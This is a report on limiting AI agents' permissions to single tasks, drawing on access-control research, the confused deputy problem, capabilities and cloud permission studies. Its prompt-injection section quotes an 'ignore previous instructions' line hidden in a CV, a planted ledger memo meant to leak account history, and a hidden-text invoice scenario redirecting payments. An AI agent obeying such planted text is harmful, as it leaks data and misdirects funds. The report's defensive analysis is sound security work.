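# Just-in-time, task-scoped permissions for AI agents in role-based enterprise systems

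## Roles, permissions and AI agents in company systems

Access control determines who may do what with an organization's data and software. Most companies base it on identity. When a request arrives, the system checks the permissions of the person or program that sent it, then allows or refuses the request. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, now send such requests alongside employees. Companies tend to give an agent, like a new employee, a standing set of permissions broad enough for anything the job might involve. Just-in-time permissions narrow that set by granting access only for a limited time, and task-scoped permissions do so by granting access only for the current task.

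### From lists of names to roles

A system runs two checks on a request, and people often confuse them. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization determines what that party may do. *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (O'Connor and Loomis, 2010), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates authentication with a cash machine, which needs both a bank card and a PIN. Authorization then determines whether the customer may withdraw 5,000 euros. With agents, authorization is the harder part, because an agent whose identity and credentials are valid can still do something nobody wanted.

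In security engineering, a *principal* is any user, service or agent that a system identifies and assigns permissions to. A *permission* allows an operation on a particular object, such as reading a file or writing to a table.

The simplest way to record permissions is an access control list. Each file, table or application has a list of principals and what each may do with it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, picture a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who checks callers. Lists work well for ten employees and a few shared folders, but they become laborious for ten thousand employees, because an administrator who wants to know what one person can do has to check every list in the company. Lists also tend to grow, because employees ask for permissions they lack but, as O'Connor and Loomis point out, rarely ask to lose one.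 This build-up of permissions that administrators never remove is called privilege creep.

*Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) describes a system in which an administrator gives permissions to roles, such as teller or accountant, and then gives those roles to people. New employees get an existing role, and employees who leave lose theirs. Ferraiolo and Kuhn wrote that no other approach made sense for an organization with high staff turnover.

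Their model has three rules. A user must have an active role before doing anything. That role must be one the user is authorized to hold. And the user can execute a transaction only if the transaction belongs to the active role:

exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s))

Here s is the user, t the transaction, AR(s) the user's active role, and TA(r) the set of transactions authorized for role r. A transaction is a procedure together with the data it uses. Ferraiolo and Kuhn wanted systems to distinguish a bank teller's deposit from a supervisor's correction, even though both may need the same read and write access to the same files.

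In the formula, holding the role is necessary for the transaction but does not guarantee it, so a company may add restrictions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a trainee who has the supervisor role but can use only part of it. A *task grant* is a permission that covers only the actions and resources one task needs and ends with the task. It would be another such restriction, and nothing in the original theory of roles rules it out.

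### Least privilege, and why firms stopped at the role

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that investigators would have fewer programs to audit if someone misused a privilege. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Without it, narrow permissions protect little, because a program that passed one check at the start could then exceed them.

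Ferraiolo and Kuhn tell the administrator to identify the user's job, work out the minimum privileges for it, and confine the user to those. But "job" is ambiguous. In practice a role describes a post, such as accounts clerk, which someone may hold for years, but "job" could also mean a single task, such as processing one invoice. A well-designed role satisfies least privilege for the post, but throughout the day it gives the clerk more privileges than the current task needs.

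Companies had sound reasons to settle for assigning permissions by job. O'Connor and Loomis concluded that strict least privilege may cost too much in practice. A firm then has to grant either too many permissions, which people might misuse, or too few, in which case work stops, or an employee borrows a colleague's account and the firm loses track of who did what.

Their estimates suggest how much companies lose when staff have too little access. In a hypothetical financial firm with 10,000 employees, roles saved about $24,000 a year in administrators' labour, but nearly $300,000 in time that staff would otherwise have spent without the access they needed. The largest saving, about $1.1 million, came from easier upkeep and certification of the access policy. One company told them that business managers could understand a role but not the name of a mainframe transaction. Setting up roles required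 an average of $241 per employee and about 18 months of work. Even so, the share of staff covered by roles in US organizations with more than 500 employees rose from under 4% in 1995 to about 41% in 2009.

Narrowing permissions further, to single tasks, would have meant changing a person's permissions many times a day, and a clerk with sixty invoices to pay cannot file sixty access requests. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, attributes the choice of roles to the human time and coordination these changes would have required.

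Roles do support separation of duty, a protection that matters for payments. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example, no single person should be able both to initiate a payment and to authorize it. O'Connor and Loomis describe a trader at the French bank Société Générale whose combined permissions let him create fictitious trades, and the bank lost 4.9 billion euros. Separation of duty keeps dangerous permissions apart, but it does not fit permissions to tasks, so every permission left in a role is available for every task.

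Two other models allow finer distinctions than roles do. Attribute-based access control applies written rules to facts about the user, the resource and the situation, such as job title, location or time of day. Relationship-based access control uses stored connections. For example, an employee may read a document because she belongs to the team that owns its folder. Either model could base access on the task, but only if someone records the task as an attribute or a relationship.

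### Tools, tokens and short tasks

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. A tool is a function that acts on something outside the model, such as by querying a database, sending an email or creating a payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps of a tool call. The host, the program that runs the agent, shows the model a list of tool definitions. The model produces a structured call that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host executes the call and returns the result, which may influence the model's next choice.

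The credential behind such a call is often an access token, a signed piece of data that expires and identifies the caller and what it may do. An issuing service creates the token after authenticating the agent. The host attaches it to each request, and the receiving service checks the signature, the expiry time and the scope (the list of permitted operations) before it acts. If the scope is "create payments", any payment passes the scope check. The receiving service cannot determine which invoice the agent is working on unless the token or another record identifies it.

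A plain token also works for anyone who steals it. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock proposes tokens that expire with the task and work only with a cryptographic key held by the host. An existing standard called DPoP binds tokens to keys in this way by requiring a fresh proof of the key with every request. The proof covers the request's type and address but not its body, which would normally contain a payment's amount and payee. The binding therefore stops a thief who has the token without the key, but not a legitimate agent that fills in the wrong payee.

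Parkinson and colleagues show how wide tokens can be in practice with the example of a coding assistant connected to the software-hosting site GitHub. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools there. A narrower token would be enough for that request, but the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which means changing code, and the one after may concern another repository.

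This variety is one reason roles suit agents badly. Another is that a single run is short, often a matter of minutes according to Silverlock, while the credentials that companies issue to software often last much longer and can be reused after the work is done. Noyan observed in an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), that companies still tend to fix an agent's permissions when they set it up, based on what the role might ever need. Many of those permissions may never be used. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, identities used only 1% of their permissions.

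If people instead have to approve each extra permission, they stop reading the prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent.

Agents have an advantage over clerks because their tasks arrive as text that software can read. A program can work out the permissions for each task when the task is assigned, and Noyan argues that this removes the effort that made per-task permissions impractical for people. The argument about effort is good, but getting the permissions right is harder because the text usually gives a goal without specifying the steps. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that an agent may discover which resource or tool it needs only after seeing intermediate results.

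### Prompt injection

An agent also reads text that its user did not write, such as emails, web pages and invoices. Prompt injection occurs when the agent follows text in this content as if it were an instruction. The news site The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

Developers can train models to resist such text, and can mark which parts of a model's input are only data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that this will ever be enough. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) argues that these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none built in. The NCSC prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its own permissions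 on behalf of someone who lacks them. In advice quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, it recommends reducing the risk and impact instead of hoping for a fix. Permissions can reduce the impact by limiting what an agent can do after it mistakes a forged instruction for a real one, though they cannot prevent the mistake.

Even permissions drawn up for a single task may be exploitable. In Silverlock's worked example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. A memo in one ledger contains planted text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case with the processor. The task's permissions include opening support cases for genuine exceptions. Silverlock's design blocks the attempt with an additional rule that removes the agent's outside channels as soon as it is about to receive protected data.

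### Paying invoice 4417

For example, a company's agent might hold an accounts-payable role with 40 permissions, including one to edit supplier records. Someone asks it to pay the supplier Larch 480 euros for invoice 4417. The task needs only two permissions, one to read that invoice and one to create that payment.

The role gives the agent 38 permissions it doesn't need, and the two it needs are also broader than the task because they let it read any invoice and create any payment.

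Now suppose that whoever prepared the invoice file hid some text in it. The text may induce one of three misuses.

| Misuse | What the agent does | How it departs from the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Changed bank details | Replaces the account number in Larch's supplier record | An action outside the task |
| 2. Wrong payee | Pays 480 euros to somebody else | The right action with a wrong argument |
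| 3. Double payment | Pays Larch 480 euros, then does so again | The correct payment, made twice |

The authorization check allows all three requests under the role because the agent is authenticated, its token is valid, and each request falls within its 40 permissions.

Changing the bank details may do the most harm, because the new account number stays in the record. Every later payment to Larch goes to the attacker, even if someone else makes it or the agent has lost its access. A grant without permission to edit supplier records would prevent this. Payment to the wrong payee is harder to stop, because the agent needs permission to create a payment. The grant must specify the payee and amount as well as the action, and the system must compare them with the request. In a double payment, both payments have the correct details, so only a record of what the agent has already done will catch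 the duplicate. This can also happen without an attacker. Zhou and Zhang note that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. For example, the agent might send a payment again because the bank's confirmation failed to arrive.

A time limit alone does little against any of the three. It shortens the *exposure window*, the time during which a permission exists and could be misused, which helps against a token stolen last month. But the agent reads the hidden text during the task, when its permissions have to be active.

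*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers scope permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity. Many systems that aim to do this still record the permission against an identity, for example by allowing a particular agent to create payments until 10:15. An older alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Does a task-scoped permission tied to an identity protect the company as a capability would, or does it only shorten the time in which the agent can misuse its access?

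## The compiler that overwrote a billing file: what capabilities prevent

The case for capabilities usually starts with an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988) describes it in *The Confused Deputy*, with minor details changed, and dates it to about 1977. Hardy had thought capabilities "neat and tidy" but came to see them as necessary after the accident.

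### A file name and two sources of permission

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its programmers had the compiler record them in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

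Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Three steps followed:

1. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
2. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. The license covered everything in SYSX, so the check passed.
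3. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

The check worked as its designers intended, but the compiler had permissions from two sources. Customers gave it their permissions by running it, and Tymshare had given it the license. The programmers meant it to use the license for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output, but a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not indicate which permission the request relied on.

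Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Karp (2026) writes in the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy* that it "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else". Ambient authority makes this possible. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone allowed through.

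### Why more rules did not help

Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could have refused file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused names in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output in it. Refusing (SYSX)BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and the programmers would have had to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when they wrote it and became unsafe when Tymshare added the license.

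Changing the operating system's rules didn't work either. Each clause that let programs open more files created security holes in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke programs that people legitimately used. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Tymshare then added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. This fixed the compiler, because a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the new call did not cover the system's permissions for things other than files.

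Narrowing the license would not have been enough either. Suppose Tymshare had limited it to the one file the compiler needed, (SYSX)STAT, as a perfect task grant would. The billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a discussion that Miller (2026) opened, Karp concludes that least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with confused deputies. That is a little too strong, since a narrower license gives an attacker fewer files to target. But a company can fit an agent's permissions exactly to a task and still have a confused deputy.

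### Passing the file instead of its name

In Hardy's solution, the compiler uses its own capability to write to the statistics file and a second capability, supplied by the customer, to write the debugging output. Because a capability is itself the permission, the operating system doesn't need to look up a file name or check a license. Customers who have no capability to the billing file can't pass one to the compiler, so they can't direct debugging output there.

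Heiser (2025), in the lecture *Object Capabilities*, shows the same case in a few lines of modern code. A user, Alice, asks a compiler to write its output to the compiler's own log file. Opening the file fails because Alice has no capability for it, although the compiler has one.

Ordinary Unix systems already have something similar. When a program opens a file, the system gives it a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file, and the program can pass the descriptor to another program. Miller and colleagues regard descriptors as nearly equivalent to capabilities.

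Hardy feared that a system built this way would fill its storage with capabilities. In practice, his group's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He also warned against adding capabilities on top of traditional permissions, since the combined disadvantages outweighed the gains in some systems that tried it.

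### Seven properties

Miller and colleagues argue that access control lists and capabilities differ in how subjects (whoever or whatever holds permissions) name resources and in how permissions change over time. Many people regard the two as ways to store the same table, which leaves out both differences. The table has a row for each subject, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. A list attached to a file is a column, and the set of capabilities a program holds is a row. Of the seven properties Miller and colleagues use to compare systems, the major capability systems have all seven, while typical access-list systems, such as Unix file permissions, have only one.

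| Property | Definition | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | Naming a resource always conveys the right to use it | Someone can name a resource they may not use, and a deputy will act on it |
| B. Dynamic subject creation | Running programs can create new subjects | One run of a program cannot have fewer permissions than the account it runs under |
| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | Each subject manages the permissions it holds | The power to change one permission usually brings power over a resource's entire list |
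| D. No ambient authority | A subject must select the authority it uses | A deputy cannot match each permission to its purpose |
| E. Composability of authorities | Resources can also be subjects | Nobody can put a switch between a holder and a resource |
| F. Access-controlled delegation channels | A subject can pass authority only to a subject it has access to | Permissions can spread to anyone |
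| G. Dynamic resource creation | New resources can appear, each with its own permissions | Permissions cover broad, fixed categories |

Miller and colleagues consider the confused deputy problem hopeless without property D and best handled with property A. A implies D because every request has to name a resource, and if the name carries the authority, whoever makes the request also chooses the authority. But D does not imply A. A person with a ring of keys has no ambient authority, but can still try every key on a door that someone else pointed out until one works. An agent's host that tries each stored token until a service accepts one would have the same weakness.

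Least privilege needs B and G. Access lists have to name their subjects, and administrators can keep the lists accurate only if the subjects change slowly, so systems use broad subjects such as user accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system in which each running process was a separate subject. An agent's run to pay invoice 4417 would therefore have the same permissions as every other run under the same account. As an example of a system lacking G, they cite a Unix permission flag that allows a program to change the ownership of any file on the machine and cannot be limited to one file.

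A capability itself cannot be taken back, as critics had long said, but property E allows a way around this. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol and be able to end it later. She creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a revoker, and gives Bob the forwarder. Messages he sends to it pass through the revoker to Carol. When Alice signals the revoker to stop, it drops its link to Carol. Bob still holds the forwarder, but his messages no longer reach her. If Bob has passed the forwarder to Ted, Ted loses access too. Redell described this construction in 1974.

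A finance system could give the invoice agent a forwarder that allows a single payment to Larch, then close it as soon as the payment goes through. That would prevent the double payment and end the agent's access after the task.

Property F makes confinement possible, meaning that a set of programs cannot leak authority to outsiders. Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already has access to both, so two unconnected groups cannot become connected. Boebert argued in 1984 that capability systems could not enforce confinement. In his example, a program writes a capability into shared memory and a program with a different security clearance reads it out. Miller and colleagues answer that the attack works only where capabilities are ordinary data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data.

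Access tokens are ordinary data, so anyone who can copy one can pass it on. This makes them more like keys than like the object references Miller and colleagues have in mind. Binding a token to a cryptographic key, as DPoP does, stops a thief from using it but does not control which other programs the legitimate holder will act for.

On a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter complained that the paper's comparison used examples that suited capabilities and allowed them clever constructions while denying the same to access lists. The VMS operating system, for instance, could merge a file's list with others belonging to the running program or its group. Frantz (2015), in a reply also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, said that the capability constructions were part of the original model, which working systems had used since the 1970s. In that model, a program can get a capability only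 by starting with it, receiving it or creating the object it refers to.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) give some support to Leichter's complaint in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They point out that only property A is supposed to be impossible for access lists, and see no theoretical reason why an access-control system could not have B to G. For example, a company that creates a new identity for each agent run would be moving towards B.

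### When a third party supplies the name

In *ACLs Don't* (2009), Tyler Close argued that access lists fail whenever an interaction has more than two principals, because information needed for the access decision gets lost as messages pass from one party to the next. HP Laboratories released the paper as a report after a security conference had rejected it.

In a message to a web standards mailing list, Close (2009) describes a photo manager and a printing service that both use the same storage service. The photo manager asks the printing service for a new print job. The printing service should create an empty file at the storage service, let the photo manager write to it, and reply with the file's address. The photo manager then asks the storage service to copy the photo to that address. A dishonest printing service replies with the address of another of the user's photos instead. The storage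 service receives the request from the photo manager, which has permission to write to that address, so it overwrites the other photo.

Ian Hickson objected that the photo manager should not have trusted an address from outside. Close asked what validation it should have done. The photo manager could have compared the address with a list of its own photos, but Hardy rejected that kind of special check for the compiler, and every program would need one for every kind of resource. Close preferred web-keys, which are unguessable web addresses that themselves carry permission. The printing service could then return only addresses it had received or created, and it would have no address for the user's other photo.

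Web browsers have a similar problem. A browser automatically attaches a user's cookies, which prove that the user has logged in, to requests for the matching site. A hostile page can therefore make the browser send a request under the user's authority, an attack known as cross-site request forgery. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to Hardy's compiler. The usual defence is to put an unguessable secret in the legitimate form and require it in each request, since the attacker does not have it.

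An agent's host attaches an access token to tool calls in much the same way, and the agent also passes identifiers between parties. For example, it copies an account number from Larch's invoice file into a payment request. The finance system checks whether the agent has permission to create payments. It cannot detect that the number came from whoever prepared the file. A delegation token would name the user who requested the payment, but that user did not supply the number either.

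Having the agent use the user's own credential is no better. Karp (2022) objects that a deputy could then use any of the user's permissions, and that the method prevents confusion only when a request has a single argument. A payment request doesn't meet that condition, because it has at least a payee and an amount.

### What capabilities do not prevent

Rajani and colleagues tested these claims mathematically. They defined a small programming language and ran it under two sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks permission each time a program writes to a memory location. Under capabilities with property A, the system stops a program from ever obtaining a write capability it may not use. Both sets of rules keep programs from writing where they have no permission.

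Their first theorem is that access control allows every step the capability rules allow, and some that the capability rules forbid. Suppose a program may write to location r₁ but not to r₂, and it tries to store a reference to r₂ in r₁. Access control allows this and would block the program only if it later tried to write to r₂. The capability rules stop the program when it tries to store the reference. This stricter rule causes practical problems in a company, where people often need to mention a record they cannot open.

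To decide whether capabilities prevent confused-deputy attacks, Rajani and colleagues needed a definition. A program is free of such attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, at least one of two conditions holds: the attacker's code cannot affect the final value, or the attacker could have written that value directly. Hardy's compiler fails under access control and passes under capabilities. A two-line program fails under both:

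- attacker: r′ := 42
- deputy: r := contents of r′

The attacker can write to r′ but not to r. The deputy has its own capability to r and copies the contents of r′ into it. The deputy uses the right capability for the purpose its programmer intended, but the attacker still determines what is written to r. Rajani and colleagues call this implicit designation, because the attacker provides no capability and only influences how the deputy uses one it already has. They compare it to an attacker who smuggles database commands through a web server.

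An agent can be made to pay the wrong account in the same way. If it has a capability to create payments and takes the account number from the invoice file, hidden text in that file can redirect the money without supplying any capability. If the capability only allows a payment of 480 euros to Larch's account, the text can't change the amount or the account. But some trusted part of the company's software has to fix the account first.

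Capabilities do prevent all such attacks if neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory contains a capability to a sensitive location that the attacker cannot write to. Rajani and colleagues admit that this condition makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes, since a deputy usually has to do things its callers cannot.

Mark Miller, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, gave a similar answer in the mailing-list thread where Karp asked for a proof that capability systems exclude confused deputies. He said the guarantee holds if a deputy refers to resources only through capabilities. Many normal deputies do not do this, though most are safe anyway. William Leslie showed that a programmer can easily lose the protection by having the deputy keep its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one by name. Because language models work in text, a tool might take a supplier's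 name and look up the matching capability, which would lose the protection in the same way.

Rajani and colleagues therefore turned to provenance tracking, which records who has influenced each value. The system labels a value with a level of trust no higher than that of any principal whose data went into it. It allows a write only if

ℓ ≥ O(r)

where ℓ is the value's label and O(r) is the owner of the location. In the two-line program, the 42 carries the attacker's low label, so the deputy cannot copy it into r.

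A lower-overhead version of this method follows values as programs copy them. It misses cases where the attacker's data affects only which branch of a program runs, such as when the deputy writes 41 if r′ contains "true" and 42 otherwise. The full version also lowers the label inside such branches, and Rajani and colleagues prove that it prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language. In their five attack examples, the capability rules guarantee protection in two, the lower-overhead version stops four and the full version stops all five. The full version also halts two of five harmless programs.

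Some outside influence is legitimate. Tymshare's bill had to depend on the customer's source code, and a payment has to depend on the supplier's invoice. Rajani and colleagues let programmers endorse parts of a program where they accept such influence, but their guarantee doesn't cover those parts. In accounts payable, endorsement might mean comparing the invoice with a purchase order and the account number with the supplier record, and the protection would then depend on how reliable those checks are.

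### Whether an action continues the original request

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, argues that holding a token or capability shows that the holder may do something, but not that the holder is using it to carry out the request that started the work. An agent may have its own service credential, a user's token and several tool-specific permissions. If a request for one task leads it to use a permission it holds for another, a check on the credential alone will pass. Binding the credential to a key only establishes that the right agent is presenting it.

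Gallo's remedy has two conditions. Each step must come with evidence that it follows from the step before, and its permissions must satisfy

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is the set of permissions at step i. The set can shrink but never grow. If the original request allows only reading invoice 4417 and paying Larch, an attempt to edit the supplier record is invalid, even if the agent's role permits it. A system could also drop the payment permission after the first payment, and no later step in the chain could recover it.

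Gallo proves that three things cannot coexist: authorization that ignores where a request came from, agents that hold their own permissions alongside the request's, and safety from confused deputies. The proof is short because a check that ignores a request's history cannot distinguish two requests by their history. Gallo accepts that a capability supplied with a request still rules out the classic confused deputy for that step, but finds a gap in longer chains, where a program may keep the capability and use it for something else. Nonces (numbers valid for one use) and tokens that include the context of a request also count as partial forms of continuity. A token that identifies its task would therefore help, provided the receiving service checks the task.

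The hardest part, linking the steps with evidence that cannot be forged, remains unsolved. Gallo assumes such evidence exists and leaves its construction to other work. A manipulated agent might also present an action caused by a request as its own initiative, and so start a new chain with its own broader permissions.

A permission system for agents can be compared with capabilities on five benefits:

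- No ambient authority: each request selects the permission it uses.
- Designation joined to authority: whoever names a resource also supplies the right to use it.
- Narrowing on delegation: a holder can pass on less than it has, and never more.
- Fine-grained subjects: a single run of an agent can have permissions of its own.
- Revocation: whoever granted access can end it early, including for anyone who received it from the original holder.

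## Unused permissions in cloud systems: how large the excess is

A *standing permission* is one that a principal holds all the time, even when not using it. All 40 permissions in the accounts-payable role are standing permissions, so the agent still has them at night, when there is nothing to pay. The best measurements of this excess come from cloud systems, because Amazon Web Services (AWS) and its competitors express permissions as written policies, which researchers can compare with what the software does.

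### How the excess builds up

Privilege creep often begins when an employee changes jobs, such as from purchasing to accounts payable, and keeps the old permissions after getting the new ones. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* also lists temporary grants and inherited group memberships as causes. With software accounts, there is no resignation or retirement to prompt anyone to remove their access.

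Other permissions are excessive from the start. Administrators put people and programs into groups to keep the number of policies manageable. Each member then gets permissions that only some members use, as *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) points out. If a company sets up a new agent by copying an existing role, the agent gets that role's excess permissions too.

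Developers also write broad policies because they don't yet know what their software will need. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, give the example of an instructor who sets up access for teaching assistants before choosing folder names, so she allows access to all folders with a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for any text. The entry "s3:*", for instance, permits every operation in Amazon's storage service, S3.

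Cloud providers offer ready-made "managed" policies for common uses, but these often grant more access than a given customer needs. The provider can also change them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, recount that in December 2021 AWS accidentally added the right to read stored files to a managed support policy that should have given access only to information about the files.

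Companies try to catch excess permissions with access reviews, in which managers periodically confirm or revoke their staff's permissions. Ten experts interviewed for *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) estimated on average that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organizations are excessive. In a real review that the paper cites, managers revoked 1.2%. Managers have good reason to approve permissions, because a wrong revocation interrupts someone's work and everyone soon knows who made it, whereas a wrong approval goes unnoticed and any blame is shared with everyone who approved the permission before.

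Baumer and colleagues also asked 102 participants, mostly students, to review 160 permissions in an invented marketing department. Half were excessive, and a written guide explained what each team needed. No one's real work depended on the decisions, yet participants who saw no preselected answer approved 57.8% of the permissions. When the software preselected rejection, approvals fell to 51.8%, but the decisions were no more accurate. Two of the four researchers work for Nexis, which sells the review software used in the experiment.

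### Comparing policies with code

Yeboah-Duako and Datta avoided asking anyone what was excessive and read the code instead. They studied serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. Each function is a principal with permissions of its own. Their tool, PrivLess, works in four steps:

1. It traces the code of each function, including other code that the function calls, and lists every request to an AWS service.
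2. It looks up the permission each request needs. No provider publishes a complete list, so Yeboah-Duako and Datta compiled one from documentation, naming conventions and other evidence.
3. It corrects the result against the developer's policy. It drops any permission the developer never granted, and adds back some that the code does not visibly use but that fit the services and type of access it does use.
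4. It subtracts the required permissions from the granted ones.

For a function f, the excess is

G(f) \ R(f)

where G(f) is the set of permissions granted, R(f) is the set required, and the backslash means "in the first set but not the second".

In one task-management application, five functions share a database table. A single policy allows each function six database operations, but each uses only one. The function that lists tasks, for example, could also delete them. PrivLess cuts the total from 30 grants to five, a reduction of 83%.

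Of 789 applications, 376 (47.7%) had permissions they did not need. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions and the code required 1,896, so 99.65% could be removed. That percentage is for all permissions combined; the median application had nine and needed one. The paper's introduction and results section give different averages, and the paper does not explain why.

Less than a quarter of the applications held about 98% of all the permissions granted, because they used wildcards for operations. These 184 applications had an average of 2,878 permissions each, while the other 605 had about 15. Yeboah-Duako and Datta put the possible reduction in permissions at 62% for applications without wildcards. It was 41% for those that gave each function its own policy, but only 52 applications relied on such policies alone.

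Some of the percentages for single applications are inflated. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report a 95.8% reduction, from 522 permissions to 22, for a photo-management application with 18 functions. They reach 522 by counting the same 29 permissions once per function, but they count the remaining 22 only once. PrivLess would leave each function with 22 of its 29 permissions, a reduction of 24%. The seven it removes are for a face-recognition service that the code never calls. If the overall totals also mix these counting methods, the overall figure of 99.65% is too high as well, although the wildcard grants are so large that a wide gap would remain.

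The study also underestimates the excess in one respect, because it counts operations, not the resources they apply to. A function that can read every file store counts the same as one that can read only one. In 354 applications, a policy contained a wildcard covering every resource in the account. The invoice agent's permission to read any invoice is the same kind of excess.

Some excess permissions are more dangerous than others. Privilege-escalation rights let their holder obtain stronger permissions, for example by taking on another role. In the detailed results, 93 of the 789 applications (11.8%) had such rights and 19 needed them, so at least 74, or 9% of the sample, had escalation rights they didn't need. The abstract gives this share as 18.8%, which must refer to a smaller group that the paper does not define. Another 12 applications had permissions that could help an attacker avoid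 detection, such as by turning off activity logs, and none of them needed these.

### What the sample and the method can miss

Yeboah-Duako and Datta drew their sample from public code on GitHub. They started with 167,290 repositories tagged "serverless", kept those with at least ten stars, and searched them for applications built with one popular deployment tool. They found 2,244 that ran on AWS and used one of three language groups, but only 886 of these included a policy for a function, and the analysis failed on 97. Public projects include starter templates and demonstrations, whose developers may care less about permissions than a bank would. Companies' private systems could have more or fewer unused permissions.

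PrivLess can also overlook permissions that an application needs, because it misses requests that go through some third-party libraries or bypass Amazon's standard programming tools. Its estimate of the excess is then too high, and a policy based on that estimate would break part of the application. The correction in step 3 can cause the opposite error by keeping permissions that nobody needs.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta checked the results by running applications under both the old and the reduced policies. In a local emulator of AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before. On AWS itself, 21 did, and deployment problems caused nearly all the other failures. They attribute only one failure to a permission that PrivLess had wrongly removed. This is encouraging, but 31 functions is a small number compared with the 1,293 in the study.

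The method suits serverless functions because their code determines which requests they can make. An agent's code does not determine which of its tools it will use, because the model chooses them as it works. Reading the code would show that the invoice agent can edit supplier records, but not whether it needs to do so to pay Larch.

### What the security companies measure

Three security companies publish figures from the systems they monitor or scan. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports the age of access keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. Veza (2025) counts accounts that nobody uses or owns. Tenable (2026) looks for identities with dangerous permissions, including roles that AI services can take on. *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (Tenable, 2026) adds figures for machine identities. The percentages have different denominators, so they cannot be compared or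 averaged.

| Company | Finding | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog | 30% (AWS), 29% (Google Cloud) and about 13% (Microsoft Entra) have a key over three years old | Software and user identities with at least one active key, among Datadog's customers |
| Veza | 38% are dormant, and 8% have no owner in personnel records | User accounts in the login systems of the companies analyzed |
| Tenable | 18% have a role with critical or high excess permissions that AWS AI services can assume | Organizations |
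| Tenable | 73% (SageMaker) and 70% (Bedrock agents) are inactive | Roles for these two AWS AI services |
| Tenable | 52% have critical excess permissions, against 37% for people | Machine identities, but see below |

Datadog's percentages for AWS and Google have risen since 2023, when they were 20% and about 17%. A key's age measures the exposure window, which is how long a thief could have been using the key. It doesn't measure the amount of excess permission, because an old key may allow only a single harmless operation and a new one may allow everything.

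The accounts Veza counted as dormant had shown no activity for at least 90 days. Their permissions are probably the easiest to remove, but they are weak evidence about accounts in daily use. Veza also reports an average of 96,000 permissions per identity. That number depends heavily on how permissions are counted, because access to a folder of a thousand files could count as one permission or a thousand. The newer report also puts inactive users' share of permissions at 16.5%, but that figure already appeared in a Veza release from 2024, so it may not be a fresh measurement.

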